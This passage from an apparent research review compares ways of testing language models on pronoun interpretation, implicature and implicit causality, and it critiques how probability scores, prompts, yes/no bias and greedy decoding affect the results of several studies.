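The models scored higher with prompts than by direct probability in nearly every condition. The exceptions were mainly small Flan-T5 models judging one sentence at a time. The gap was largest for the three Qwen2 models, which scored very low by direct probability but often close to 100 per cent when a prompt offered both sentences. Cho concludes that neither method is consistently better, although the accuracy results favour prompts more clearly than that conclusion suggests.

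The direct method might fail here even if a model draws the inference. The sentence with "not" is longer, which usually lowers its probability. It would also be strange to write, because a speaker who relies on the listener to infer "not excellent" has no need to add it, whereas "The movie is excellent" is a natural way to strengthen the praise. The score therefore depends on both what the first sentence implies and what people tend to write after it. Pronoun-completion tasks have much the same problem.

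The prompted scores may be too high for a different reason. In the paper's description of the two-option prompt, the "not excellent" sentence is option 1, and the score is the probability of "1" minus that of "2". The paper does not mention reversing the options, as both Hu and Levy and Song and colleagues did. If the order never changed, a model that always gave "1" the higher probability would score 100 per cent, whatever the sentences were.

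The Qwen models' results look like an example of this. In seven of the nine conditions with two options, their accuracy did not vary across the 60 word pairs, and in an eighth it hardly varied. A model that drew these inferences as people do would make some of them more often than others. When the same models judged one sentence at a time, their accuracy did vary, so the flat results probably don't mean that they treat every scale alike.

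The score also counts "not excellent" as correct for every item, although people draw some of these inferences only weakly. And because "good" does not logically imply "excellent", a model could reject "excellent" without making the implicature. To get the item right in the version with separate judgements, it would then need only a slightly higher probability of "Yes" for "not excellent" than for "excellent".

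The two methods agreed poorly across items, with correlations between −.15 and .27. Some were bound to be low because some scores barely varied, leaving little variation to correlate. The study is therefore good evidence that direct measurement is not always the better test, but much weaker evidence that the prompted answers show genuine pragmatic inference.

### How well do recent models answer questions about pronouns?

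The results on engines and trains came from small models, and the best models available now do much better at some pronoun questions. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compared more than 40 model configurations with 73 people on 174 uses of "they" from Reddit comments. The task was to decide whether "they" was plural, generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or singular (one specific person).

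| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best individual person | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3, the best model, with web search | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of 48 people | 86.2% |
| Local linguistics students, average | 80.8% |
| Twenty people selected for good performance, average | 78.5% |
| People without language expertise, average | 69.0% |

Each person labelled only 48 comments, so the best person's lead over Kimi K3 is based on different sets of comments. On that person's comments, the highest-scoring model was Claude Opus 4.1 with 89.9 per cent, which differs from the person's score by about three comments.

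Still, these are impressive results on real and often informal writing. Kimi K3 labelled every plural "they" correctly and made most of its mistakes on the specific singular use. Even on that use, it was not significantly worse than the selected group of people.

However, a model can do this task without identifying the referent. If a comment says that the tenants met the landlords and "they" were angry, "plural" is the right label whichever group the model takes "they" to refer to. Hartmann also left out comments that were still ambiguous in the context of the discussion, so the results can't show how models handle a pronoun like the "it" in the engine sentence.

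People can interpret a pronoun correctly and still give an answer that is marked wrong. The instructions defined "everyone" as plural, but many participants labelled pronouns referring to it as generic. They may have understood whom "they" meant and disagreed only about the category. Accepting their answer would have raised the selected group's average from 78.5 to 79.7 per cent. On such items, a model that follows the definitions exactly gains an advantage that has little to do with understanding pronouns.

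For comments whose meaning depended on the earlier discussion, GPT-5 did worse when it could look that discussion up. With one prompt, it looked up the discussion for 106 comments, only 28 of which Hartmann had marked as needing it. Its accuracy was 84 per cent on those 106 comments and 94 per cent on the rest. Some of that gap may be because it looked up the discussion for harder comments, but the extra text also gave it more people to mix up.

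Recent reasoning models write out a series of steps before they answer. In *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, Gautam (2026) compared six models with versions that the company DeepSeek had trained on worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, computer code and logic. Three sets of questions asked whom a pronoun referred to, and three asked for the right pronoun to fill a blank, given the pronouns a person used earlier in the text.

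The additional training improved accuracy on all six sets by an average of 31 per cent relative to the original scores, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 66. Many of the results were still only a little better than guessing.

Part of the improvement came from the models learning to give usable answers, which is unrelated to pronouns. Five of the six original models had no instruction tuning, so they often failed to give a usable answer. After the extra training, incomplete and ambiguous answers almost disappeared. Llama-70B, the only original model that already followed instructions, improved less at identifying referents and got worse on two of the three fill-in sets.

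Comparisons among the Qwen models help separate the two effects. DeepSeek's training helped much more than instruction tuning alone with questions about referents, so it probably did more than improve the models' ability to follow requests. Ordinary instruction tuning helped more with filling in pronouns. However, the models had different starting points, and nobody can repeat the training with better-matched models because DeepSeek has not released its training data.

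Gautam and a second annotator also checked 720 answers by hand, and their categories show that a single answer can involve several steps. Given a sentence about an educator who uses "her" and has a meeting to discuss "___ grading policy", a model might refuse to answer, write "the", choose "his", or choose "hers". A simple score would count all four as the same failure, even though "hers" comes from the right set of pronouns for the right person and only its grammatical form is wrong.

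Of 116 answers that changed from wrong to right after the training, 78 per cent came with plausible reasoning about the referent. In one, the model replaced "he" with "William" to check whether the sentence still made sense. Other reasoning relied on who was the subject of the sentence or on gender stereotypes about names. Gautam points out that plausible reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

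Reasoning also changes what a prompted test measures. A model that writes several paragraphs about an engine and a boxcar may mention the train, and its final answer then depends on that text. The answer is good evidence of what the model can work out when asked, but much less direct evidence of how the model interprets "it" while reading or continuing the original sentence, before writing any reasoning.

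### When the probabilities are hidden

The models that answer questions best are often the hardest to test in any other way. Hu and colleagues compared sentence probabilities for davinci2 and davinci3, but they tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the two models that outscored people, only with prompts. We therefore can't compare the two methods on those models. Song and colleagues tested only open models because of this limitation.

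Commercial services can also change a model or add hidden instructions without telling the researcher. Kimi K3 is an exception among the leading models in Hartmann's study because its developer has released the model itself. Researchers with enough computing power could measure its pronoun probabilities on the same Reddit comments, while for GPT-5 they have only the replies.

Repeated sampling can partly make up for missing probabilities, but it works badly for rare words. Qwen's two probabilities for "them" were .005 and .012. A researcher who saw only the model's text would need about 1,400 continuations of each version just to make that difference twice its standard error. With a chatbot, the researcher would also have to ask for the continuations, so the results would still depend on how the model responded to a prompt.

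## Do models distinguish predicting the next mention from interpreting a pronoun?

The likely cause of the event is John in "John infuriated Bill" and Bill in "John praised Bill". This tendency, called implicit causality, is stronger for some verbs than others. *Implicit Causality and Pronoun Resolution in Intersubjective Discourse Relations* describes a scale from 1, where everyone who continues the sentence after "because" writes about the subject, to 0, where everyone writes about the other person. Later words can override the verb. In "John infuriated Bill because he had a short temper", "he" is Bill, even though the verb favors John.

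According to Kankowski and colleagues, even without the word "because", people explain the event in about 60 per cent of their continuations after a full stop if the verb is of this kind, compared with 20 to 25 per cent after other verbs. The verb affects both whom people mention next and whom they take "he" to mean, but in Rohde and Kehler's experiment, people chose the subject more often when the prompt already contained "He".

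Other researchers have found the same shift in Mandarin, German and Catalan. *Pronoun interpretation in Mandarin Chinese follows principles of Bayesian inference* explains the shift with the Bayesian model, in which the use of a pronoun is itself evidence that it refers to the subject.

A base model that uses more pronouns for subjects will automatically show the shift when it continues a text. An instruction-tuned model may not necessarily show it when answering separate questions about the next sentence and about a pronoun. Lam and colleagues tested whether instruction-tuned models show the human pattern in their answers to such questions.

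### Four formats

The study used 137 verbs like "infuriated" and 134 like "praised". Each verb appeared with two men and with two women, so the pronoun could always refer to either person. Each task had 541 items. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, all released in 2024. The table paraphrases the prompts.

| Format | Predicting the next mention | Interpreting "he" |
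|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Is John or Bill more likely to be the subject of the next sentence? | Is John or Bill more likely to be the referent of the pronoun? |
| Continuation | Continue with one of the characters, in a new sentence | Continue after the pronoun |
| Yes/no | Will the pronoun of the next sentence refer to John? | Does the pronoun refer to John? |
| Probability of "Yes" | The same question, scored by probability | The same question, scored by probability |

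Lam and colleagues looked for two effects. The verb effect is how much more often the model chooses the subject after "infuriated" than after "praised". The task gap is how much more often it chooses the subject when interpreting "he" than when predicting the next mention. The next table shows where they found each effect.

| Model | Binary choice | Continuation | Yes/no | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
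| Llama-8B | Verb effect for "he" only; task gap after "infuriated" only | Verb effect for "he" only; task gap reversed after "praised" | Both | Both |
| Qwen-32B | Verb effect for "he" only | Verb effect reversed for "he" | No verb effect | No verb effect |
| Llama-70B | Task gap only | Task gap only | Both | Both |
| GPT-4o | Nearly always the subject | Task gap; verb effect reversed | Both | Verb effect reversed for next mention; task gap reversed after "praised" |

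The paper's main text and appendix differ in places. For example, the main text reports both effects for Llama-70B in binary choice, but the statistical analysis showed no clear verb effect there. The table uses the results of the statistical analysis where available. Qwen's answers about the next mention were too uniform for the researchers to analyse.

Llama-70B's yes/no answers came closest to the human results. All the figures below are differences in percentage points.

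| | People | Llama-70B, yes/no | Llama-70B, probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb effect, next mention | 47.2 | 19.4 | 14 |
| Verb effect, interpreting "he" | 28.8 | 9.2 | 9 |
| Task gap after "infuriated" | 16.8 | 20.8 | 27 |
| Task gap after "praised" | 35.2 | 31 | 33 |

The human figures are those Lam and colleagues report. Rohde and Kehler's published percentages imply 46.6 and 17.4 instead of 47.2 and 16.8, a difference too small to matter.

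The model's task gaps are close to the human ones, but its verb effects are less than half as large. The choice of verbs may explain some of this shortfall. The human figures come from 40 verbs, whereas Lam and colleagues added many more from a large collection. People might also show a smaller effect on the longer list if it contains verbs with weaker effects, but nobody has tested people on the same 541 items.

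The researchers were surprised that continuation, the only format people had been given, produced the least human-like results. They were also surprised that the probability of "Yes" never matched people better than the written answer did.

The second result is weaker evidence about probabilities than it seems. For Llama-70B, the two ways of scoring the question gave similar results, with the probability slightly closer to people's responses on one of the four measures. Lam and colleagues had expected the probability to do better because Hu and Levy found an advantage for direct measurement, but the probability of "Yes" still comes from asking the model a question.

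### Why did continuation do worst?

Lam and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning is responsible, because it makes a model's continuations less varied and may make them less sensitive to implicit biases. Kankowski and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. They tested four models, before and after instruction tuning, on German sentences that ended with "because" or "and so". People who read "Mary fascinated Peter" write about Mary after "because" and about Peter after "and so". With "admired", they do the reverse. Across verbs, the preferences after "because" and after "and so" have a correlation of −.94.

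| Model | Correlation before tuning | Correlation after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | .07 | −.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .09 | −.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −.08 | −.74 |
| Mistral-12B | −.73 | −.92 |

Tuning made every model except the smallest much more human-like. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B is the same model that showed no verb effect when Lam and colleagues asked it to continue a story freely, so tuning alone can't explain that failure. The studies also differed in language and in how they generated text.

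The missing connective is a more likely cause. "Because" calls for a reason, and *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* also found human-like verb effects with "because". After a full stop, a model can write about what happened next instead. If it does, the verb effect should shrink, or even reverse for verbs like "fascinated" and "admired".

The examples Lam and colleagues print are of this kind. In one, Nick offends Steve and then decides to apologise. In another, Zack divorces Paul, and "he" later moves to a new city. GPT-4o's results would also fit, since if John infuriates Bill, Bill is likely to be the one who storms out. The regression coefficients imply that, for a typical item, GPT-4o's continuations of "He" were about the subject roughly half the time after verbs like "infuriated" but about 95 per cent of the time after verbs like "praised".

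This remains a guess, because the researchers recorded whom each continuation was about, not whether it gave a cause or a consequence. There is also some evidence against it. When Kankowski and colleagues ended their sentences with a comma, tuning raised the proportion of explanations from 15–17 per cent to between 41 and 93 per cent in all but the smallest model, compared with 81 per cent for people. But a comma in German makes a subordinate clause likely, often one beginning with "because", so the models may behave differently after a full stop. Sorting the existing continuations into causes and consequences would show whether the guess is right. If most were consequences, the reversed effect would show that the models were describing what happened next, not that they had misunderstood the verb.

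Greedy decoding, which always writes the most probable token, made things worse. Suppose a model gives "Bill" a probability of .40 as the first word of the next sentence, "He" .35 and "John" .25. Greedy decoding produces "Bill" every time, so a mild preference looks unanimous. This may be why Qwen's answers were so uniform, and why Llama-70B, on a typical item, had well under a 1 per cent chance of continuing with the subject when the sentence could start with any word, but about a 44 per cent chance after "He".

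Greedy decoding can also hide a task gap that a hundred random samples would show. If "He" is the most probable first word, the model writes it, and the rest of its text is then nearly the same as in the pronoun condition. Human percentages come from different people writing different things, so random samples would have made a fairer comparison.

Discarded continuations are a minor problem, because the researchers excluded only 2 to 9 per cent of each model's responses, compared with nearly a third of the human responses in Rohde and Kehler's experiment.

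### What does a "yes" mean here?

The yes/no format worked best, but its question about the next mention wrongly assumes that the next sentence will contain a pronoun. In the appendix's template, the model had to judge whether "the pronoun of the next sentence" would refer to John. People choosing whom to mention next could also use a name. They often do, especially for Bill, which is why human results differ between the two tasks.

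Once a pronoun is assumed, the question is about interpretation, and so is the question about "he". A model that took both questions literally and reasoned exactly as people do should therefore give the same answer to both, with no task gap at all. Llama-70B's gaps of 20.8 and 31 points resemble the human ones, but they can't have the same cause unless the model ignored the word "pronoun". (The main text describes the question differently, as asking whether the next sentence will begin with the subject. If the models saw that version, this objection is weaker.)

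The wording could also produce a gap for another reason. The question about "he" concerns a pronoun already in the text, while the question about the next sentence asks the model to commit to something not yet written, so "No" may be the more cautious reply. GPT-4o seems to be an example. The coefficients imply that, for a typical item, it answered "Yes" about 90 per cent of the time when asked about "he" and about 5 per cent of the time when asked about the next sentence. That gap is more than twice the largest human one, while the verb changed GPT-4o's answers by only a few percentage points.

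GPT-4o's probabilities don't fit its written answers. When the question was about the next sentence, the average probability of "Yes" was about .92, so under greedy decoding the written answer should have been "Yes" for at least 84 per cent of the items, but it was "Yes" for fewer than half. This could be because the researchers recorded the probability of whichever answer GPT-4o gave, including "No". The reversed effects reported for GPT-4o in this format may therefore have nothing to do with pronouns. The two Llama models' probabilities do fit their written answers.

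A general preference for "yes" or "no" could also distort the results, because the question always named the subject and every "yes" counted as choosing the subject. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". Most models had a fixed preference, some for "Yes" and others for "No". To keep this preference from inflating the scores, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was "Yes" and those whose right answer was "No", and kept the lower figure. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance.

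*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested three of the four models in the pronoun study. Braun asked 3,394 English questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and then as a yes-or-no question about the first label. Llama-8B chose the second label 479 times but answered "No", which means the same thing, 1,391 times. The count rose from 1,626 to 2,131 for Llama-70B and from 1,265 to 2,145 for GPT-4o. Llama-8B and GPT-4o also answered "No" more often when Braun asked whether they disagreed with the first label, although "No" then meant that the first label was correct.

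On the pronoun questions, Llama-8B again mostly answered "No", but Llama-70B mostly answered "Yes". The preference for "Yes" or "No" evidently depends on the material as well as the model, so Braun's results can't be used to correct the pronoun results.

Such a preference can't create the verb effect, because the question is the same after "infuriated" and "praised". But it can shrink the effect, and it can create a task gap if it is stronger for one question than for the other. The earlier formula for yes-or-no answers, P("yes") = c × r + (1 − c) × g, shows how large these distortions could be. Here r is the model's real preference for the subject, c is how often that preference decides the answer, and g is how often the model says yes otherwise. Llama-70B's average probabilities of "Yes" can be calculated from the published coefficients.

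| | Next mention, "infuriated" | Next mention, "praised" | "He", "infuriated" | "He", "praised" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing the subject | 73% | 26% | 90% | 62% |
| Llama-70B, probability of "Yes" | 65% | 51% | 93% | 83% |

These averages fit a model with exactly the human preferences, if those preferences decide about a third of its answers and the rest are "yes" 62 per cent of the time for the next mention and 94 per cent for "he". They fit a model with no real task gap equally well. Suppose such a model's preference for the subject is 73 per cent after "infuriated" and 26 per cent after "praised", with or without a pronoun. If that preference decides about a fifth of its answers about "he", and the rest are "yes" 98 per cent of the time, the last two averages come out the same.

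Asking about Bill as well would have helped. If c and g are the same for both names, then

P("yes" to John) − P("yes" to Bill) = c × (2r − 1)

The preference for "yes" cancels out, and the sign of the difference shows which man the model favours. The size of the difference still depends on c, so comparing the two tasks would also require a control question whose answer is certain, such as one about a pronoun that can only refer to John.

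### The same words under two requests

A later study, *Production and Perception in LLMs* (Marklová, Milička and colleagues, 2026), uses token probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. It tests whether a model assigns different probabilities to the same text when prompted to write it and when prompted to judge it. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each token. They then fed the same tokens back in after a reworded request for a poem, and again after a request to rate the poem.

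Rewording the writing request changed the probability of a token by .010 on average, while replacing it with the rating request changed it by .034. This was a fairly weak test, because "Please write a poem" and "I would like you to write a poem" are almost the same request. The researchers therefore repeated it with four writing prompts, some of which differed much more from each other, and three evaluation prompts. The ratio of the change from switching to evaluation to the change from switching between writing prompts fell from about 3.5 to 1.8, but every switch from writing to evaluation still caused a larger change than any switch between writing prompts. They found the same pattern in four other models, with ratios from 1.53 for Mistral-7B to 2.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. Three of the five models were instruction-tuned.

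The effect is reliable but small. In Llama, the probabilities for a poem under a request to write and under a request to evaluate still had an average correlation of .97 to .98. The difference was greatest at the start of the poem and shrank as the poem went on, though in Gemma and Qwen it did not disappear. Marklová and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how meaningful a difference of this size is.

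They describe it as similar in function to the human distinction between producing and perceiving language. The probabilities could also change for simpler reasons. A request for a poem makes the kind of poem a chatbot writes more likely, whereas a poem submitted for rating could be by anyone. A rating would normally follow "please rate the poem", so a poem may be unexpected there, which would affect the probabilities of its first words most. Adding a third kind of request, such as one to copy out a poem or count its lines, would show whether evaluation has a special effect or any change of purpose does the same.

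The experiment does not test what a pronoun refers to. A model could change the probability it assigns to every word of a poem about a tiger and a penguin and still take "he" to mean the tiger throughout. But the method could be adapted to test reference. Researchers could measure the probability of two continuations of "John infuriated Bill. He", one that fits only John and one that fits only Bill, first when the model is asked to continue the story and then when it is asked to explain who "he" is. If the relative probability of the continuations changed between the two requests, but did not change when a name replaced "He", that would be evidence that asking about a pronoun changes how the model interprets it.

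## How often do different pronoun tests disagree in other studies?

Very few studies compare a pronoun's probability with a direct answer about its referent for the same sentence. More studies compare tests that differ in smaller ways, such as reading the same pronoun choice from probabilities and from generated text. These studies give a rough idea of how much disagreement to expect from changing only the readout, the wording or the choice of texts, but they can't show which test reveals the referent.

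### One choice, two readouts

Subramonian and colleagues compared different ways of measuring the same task, in which a model had to use the right pronoun for a person after the text had made clear which one was right. They used three datasets that other researchers had built to measure misgendering, which here means using the wrong pronoun. MISGENDERED states a person's pronouns outright, while RUFF shows them in use, as in "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full". Both score pronouns by probability. TANGO also shows the pronoun in use, but the model continues the text and is scored on what it writes.

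The researchers then converted each dataset to the other format. They cut the MISGENDERED and RUFF texts off just before the blank and had the models continue. In a second version, they filled the blank with the right pronoun and had the models continue from the end of the sentence. With TANGO, they took continuations that the models had written, shortened each one so that it contained a single pronoun, and compared the probability of the text with "he", "she", "they" or "xe" in that place. ("Xe" is a coined pronoun that some people use instead of "he" or "she".)

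The study covered six models, two each from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families. The two tests disagreed on 20.2 per cent of all instances and on 24.2 per cent of those with "xe".

The two sets of verdicts agreed about 80 per cent of the time, but they were weakly correlated at best. On MISGENDERED, with the text cut off before the blank, the correlation ranged from −.05 to .18 across models and pronouns. On RUFF, it ranged from −.06 to .24. An invented example with 80 texts shows how agreement can be high when the correlation is zero.

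| | Right on both | Right by probability only | Right in generated text only | Wrong on both | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that is usually right | 63 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 80% | 0 |
| Model that is right half the time | 32 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 80% | .6 |

The first model writes the right pronoun in 63 of the 72 texts it gets right by probability, and in 7 of the 8 it gets wrong. Both proportions are 87.5 per cent, so the probability result doesn't help predict what the model will write. The second model has the same agreement rate, but it is four times as likely to write the right pronoun in a text it gets right by probability as in one it gets wrong.

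On TANGO, the correlations were between .40 and .76. Subramonian and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that models would seldom write sentences like those in MISGENDERED and RUFF. However, some agreement is to be expected on TANGO, because the probability test compares pronouns in sentences that the model itself wrote. If the model wrote "In 2017, she played the role of…", for example, the test compares "she" with other pronouns in that same sentence. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of results are not independent.

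Some of the conflicts may come from random sampling, because the probability test always selects the model's most probable pronoun, while the other test samples one. If the right pronoun has 80 per cent of the probability assigned to pronouns, the tests will conflict on about 20 per cent of the texts.

The models wrote five continuations of each text, and the comparison used only the first. Comparing the first with the second would have shown how often two continuations of the same text disagree. The paper does report how much the five varied. On MISGENDERED, they varied most for "xe", the pronoun for which the two readouts also disagreed most.

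The words after the blank are another source of conflict. In MISGENDERED, the text about Reise continues "rarely showed any emotion" after the blank, and the probability test scores the whole text. In effect, it selects the pronoun that maximises

P(pronoun | words before) × P(words after | words before, pronoun)

When a model writes its own continuation, only the first factor affects its choice of pronoun, because the words after the pronoun do not exist yet.

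### What people found in the continuations

Subramonian and colleagues scored the generated text automatically, using the first pronoun in each 50-token continuation. Two of them also read 2,400 continuations, 50 for each combination of model, dataset and pronoun, and recorded whether the model had used the right pronoun for the person, a wrong one or none. They agreed on 96 per cent of the 200 continuations that both of them read. For many models, the automatic scores matched the human judgements less often than that.

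The rule missed some misgendering and counted some where there was none. One continuation correctly begins with "him", then restarts the passage and gives the same person's pronouns as "they". The rule stops at "him", so it misses the change. In another, a dietitian whose pronoun is "him" explains that people are better at writing things down than at remembering "them" later. The rule counts "them" as misgendering the dietitian, although it refers to the things. So even a test of pronoun choice depends on someone working out what each pronoun refers to.

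The models also avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or occupation. OLMo-13B did this often, and Llama-70B did it especially for people who use "xe", although it usually got the other pronouns right. The automatic rule counted continuations without pronouns as correct. A model that rarely used pronouns for people who use "xe" could therefore pass the generation test without ever writing "xe", while the probability test forced it to choose among the four pronouns.

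The readers also noticed, but did not measure, that the models tended to give everyone in a story the same pronoun. For example, a programmer who uses "xe" might talk to a boss who also uses "xe".

### A second person in the text

The comparison left out the RUFF texts that mention two people, because the first pronoun in a continuation could refer to either of them. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues built RUFF, in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, largely to test whether a model can keep track of who is who, and only the two-person texts require this. A text that introduces the accountant with "her" can then have up to five sentences about somebody else, such as "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early". It ends with a sentence like "The accountant was asked about ___ charges for preparing tax returns", where the blank can only refer to the accountant.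 With 60 occupations and four sets of pronouns, the templates produce more than five million texts.

Adding a single sentence about another person lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people who each filled in 600 of the blanks got 99.8 per cent right. The largest models had 70 billion parameters and date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. Still, the drop shows that the 20.2 per cent conflict rate comes from the easier case, where the text mentions only one person. Nobody has measured how often the two tests conflict when the text mentions another person.

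RUFF's results can't settle this, because Gautam and colleagues scored base models by probability and chat models by their written answers. Comparing the two groups would therefore change both the model and the test.

The pronoun used for one person can affect which pronoun a model chooses for another, even when the text leaves the other person's gender open. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models to fill the blank with "she" or "he" in sentences like "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair". In some versions, an earlier sentence used "her" or "his" for the customer, which gives no information about the mechanic. Only the context varied, because the models always chose a pronoun and their choice was always read from generated text.

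Without the extra sentence, four models' pronoun choices correlated with people's ratings of how typically female each role is. When that sentence gave the customer a pronoun, those correlations disappeared, except for a weaker one in Llama-3.1-8B when the customer was male. In most of the models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's, and the models tended to repeat it. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" generally had less effect, though not in Llama.

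Kumar and colleagues also argue that this dependence on context goes beyond repetition in 19 to 52 per cent of the sentence pairs, depending on the model. Each pair contains one sentence about the mechanic and one about the customer, and the models received them in both orders. The researchers measured how strongly the second pronoun depended on the first in each order, and counted a pair if the two orders differed by more than changes in the overall frequency of "she" could explain.

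A model that copied pronouns equally often in both orders would not meet this condition, so the result rules out uniform copying. It doesn't rule out copying more often in one order than in the other, which could meet the condition. The published formula also mistakenly multiplies the two pronouns' separate probabilities instead of using their joint probability, and as printed it can never give a positive score. The researchers report positive scores, so they presumably used the correct formula in their calculations.

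In the appendix, the researchers report a more direct test of reference. They asked the same models which of the two people BLANK referred to. Phi-4 and Gemma were right 74 per cent of the time, GPT-OSS 62 per cent, Llama 58 per cent and Qwen 45 per cent, where guessing would give 50. All five nearly always recognised that the missing word was a pronoun, so they understood at least that part of the format.

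A model that takes BLANK to be the customer is right to use the customer's pronoun, so some of the apparent failures to ignore context could be mistakes about reference. One way to check is to see whether the models copied the pronoun more often in sentences where they had named the wrong person. The paper doesn't report this, although it has both kinds of answer for the same sentences.

### Changing the request

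Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied how much the wording of a request changes a model's choice of pronoun. Their texts describe one person by a physical feature, as in "There is a person with a moustache", so it is clear whom the pronoun refers to. In some versions they added an instruction to complete the description. In others they also mentioned gender, for example by telling the model to infer the person's gender as it continued.

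They compared the pronoun shares under two wordings with the distance

D = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

D is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to different pronouns. If "he" falls from .6 to .3, "she" rises from .1 to .2 and "they" rises from .3 to .5, then .3 of the probability has moved, so D is .3.

For most of the six models, the average distance was about .5. Mentioning gender had a larger effect, about .6, while adding an instruction had a smaller and less consistent one. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which changed much less overall and was affected more by instructions than by mentions of gender. The models usually shifted from "he" towards "they". Gao and Kreiss suggest that models have learned different patterns from texts that look like bias tests, but they do not claim that the models know they are being tested.

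These shifts are large, though the paper overstates what they mean. It says that at a distance of .5, the wording changes the model's choice of pronoun in roughly half of the cases. But if the probability of "he" falls from 1 to .5 and those of the other two pronouns rise to .25 each, the distance is .5 and "he" is still the model's first choice.

Some of the new wordings also changed which answers could be right. One prompt asks for the first "word" that comes to mind, and its counterpart asks for the first "gendered pronoun". In the multiple-choice templates in the appendix, the options are "He" and "She" when the prompt doesn't mention gender, but "He" and "They" when it does. If the models were given exactly those options, a shift towards "they" in that task was unavoidable.

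The study also compared token probabilities with the proportion of ten written answers that used each pronoun. The written answers showed larger shifts in all three tasks where the comparison was possible. Like greedy decoding, a forced choice can make a slight bias, or a slight change in bias, look large.

The written answers were also less complete. Gao and Kreiss dropped any condition in which more than 60 per cent of a model's answers contained no pronoun, which removed two to five of the eleven conditions for each model.

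They then made small changes to two published bias tests. In one of them, adding "Gender Bias Test:" before each question lowered the bias score of Flan-T5-XL from .85 to .24, and that of the smaller Flan-T5-large from .42 to −.10, which reverses the direction of the bias. A pronoun probability measured after an instruction is therefore a poor substitute for one measured in the bare text. It is unknown whether instructions shift the choice between "it" and "them" as much as the choice between "he" and "they".

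### Reading difficulty and comprehension questions

The studies so far have mostly tested pronoun choice. In *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chinta and colleagues (2026) instead tested noun phrases, such as "metal furniture", that refer back to something in a story. They measured the models' surprisal at these phrases. They also asked the models what the phrases referred to and had another model, Gemini, mark the written answers. Because the phrases aren't pronouns, the study is only indirect evidence about "it" and "them".

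In one story, a mechanic kicks a metal chair, goes home for a tool, and later feels foolish about having kicked "the metal furniture". People read such a phrase more slowly, and make more mistakes when questioned about it, if the thing it refers to is hard to recall. Each of the three experiments varied two things that affect recall, which gave four versions of every story. A model showed the human order if the versions that should be easiest and hardest were the easiest and hardest for it.

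| What varied | Human order in surprisal | Human order in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the title focused on the object; number of sentences since its mention | GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8B, Pythia-12B, Mistral-7B | GPT-2-XL |
| Distance and time in the story since its mention | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | GPT-2-XL |
| Whether the object was a typical example (chair or stool); whether another object in the story was | None | Llama-3.1-8B |

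The fifth model, Mistral-24B, never showed the full order. Five models and three experiments give 15 comparisons of the two measures. Surprisal gave the human order in 6 of them and the answers gave it in 3, but both did so only once, for GPT-2-XL in the first experiment. If the two measures were unrelated, we would expect about one overlap.

That is weak evidence of a real mismatch, because the numbers are small. A random ordering would put the right versions first and last one time in twelve, so 15 random results would include one or two successes. The answers had three, which is not much better than chance. Zhang and colleagues had 16 stories in the first experiment and 19 in each of the others, so they ran no significance tests.

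Ceiling effects make the answers harder to interpret. In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-24B answered so many questions correctly that their accuracy could differ little between versions. The human order is based partly on mistakes, so a model that makes hardly any can't show it. This may be why GPT-2-XL, the oldest and smallest of the five models, gave the most humanlike pattern of answers. In the third experiment, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B showed the human order, but its accuracy was low in every version.

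The researchers scaled surprisal in a way that hides the size of the differences. For each story, they set the lowest of the four values to 0 and the highest to 1, so a tiny difference between versions could count as much as a large one.

Neither measure isolates what a model takes "the metal furniture" to refer to. A model can answer the question "What piece of metal furniture did the mechanic kick out of frustration?" from the sentence in which the mechanic kicks the chair, without interpreting the later phrase. Surprisal has a different weakness, which may explain the failure in the third experiment. A wooden desk elsewhere in the story should make it harder for readers to recall the chair. But mentioning a desk probably also makes the word "furniture" more likely, which would lower the model's surprisal where human reading slows down.

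### The same question on different texts

Two tests can also disagree when both use direct questions about the referent. Porada collected pronouns from 11 datasets and turned each pronoun into a choice between two possible antecedents. Six datasets contain pronouns from existing texts, such as news reports, conversations and Wikipedia articles. The other five contain sentences that researchers wrote or adapted to be difficult, like Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators.

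Porada prompted Llama-3.1-70B with 32 worked examples and compared its accuracy with that of Maverick, a program other researchers had trained specifically to link expressions with the same referent. The table shows the results on three of the datasets.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-70B | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| OntoGUM (existing texts) | 84% | 90% |
| PreCo (existing texts) | 88% | 94% |
| Original Winograd sentences | 82% | 71% |

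Across a wider range of datasets, Llama again did better on four of the five with difficult sentences, and Maverick again did better on ordinary text. The exception among the difficult datasets was KnowRef-60K, which consists of altered forum posts rather than invented sentences. Llama would therefore seem better at interpreting pronouns to a researcher who tested only Winograd sentences, and worse to one who tested only ordinary text.

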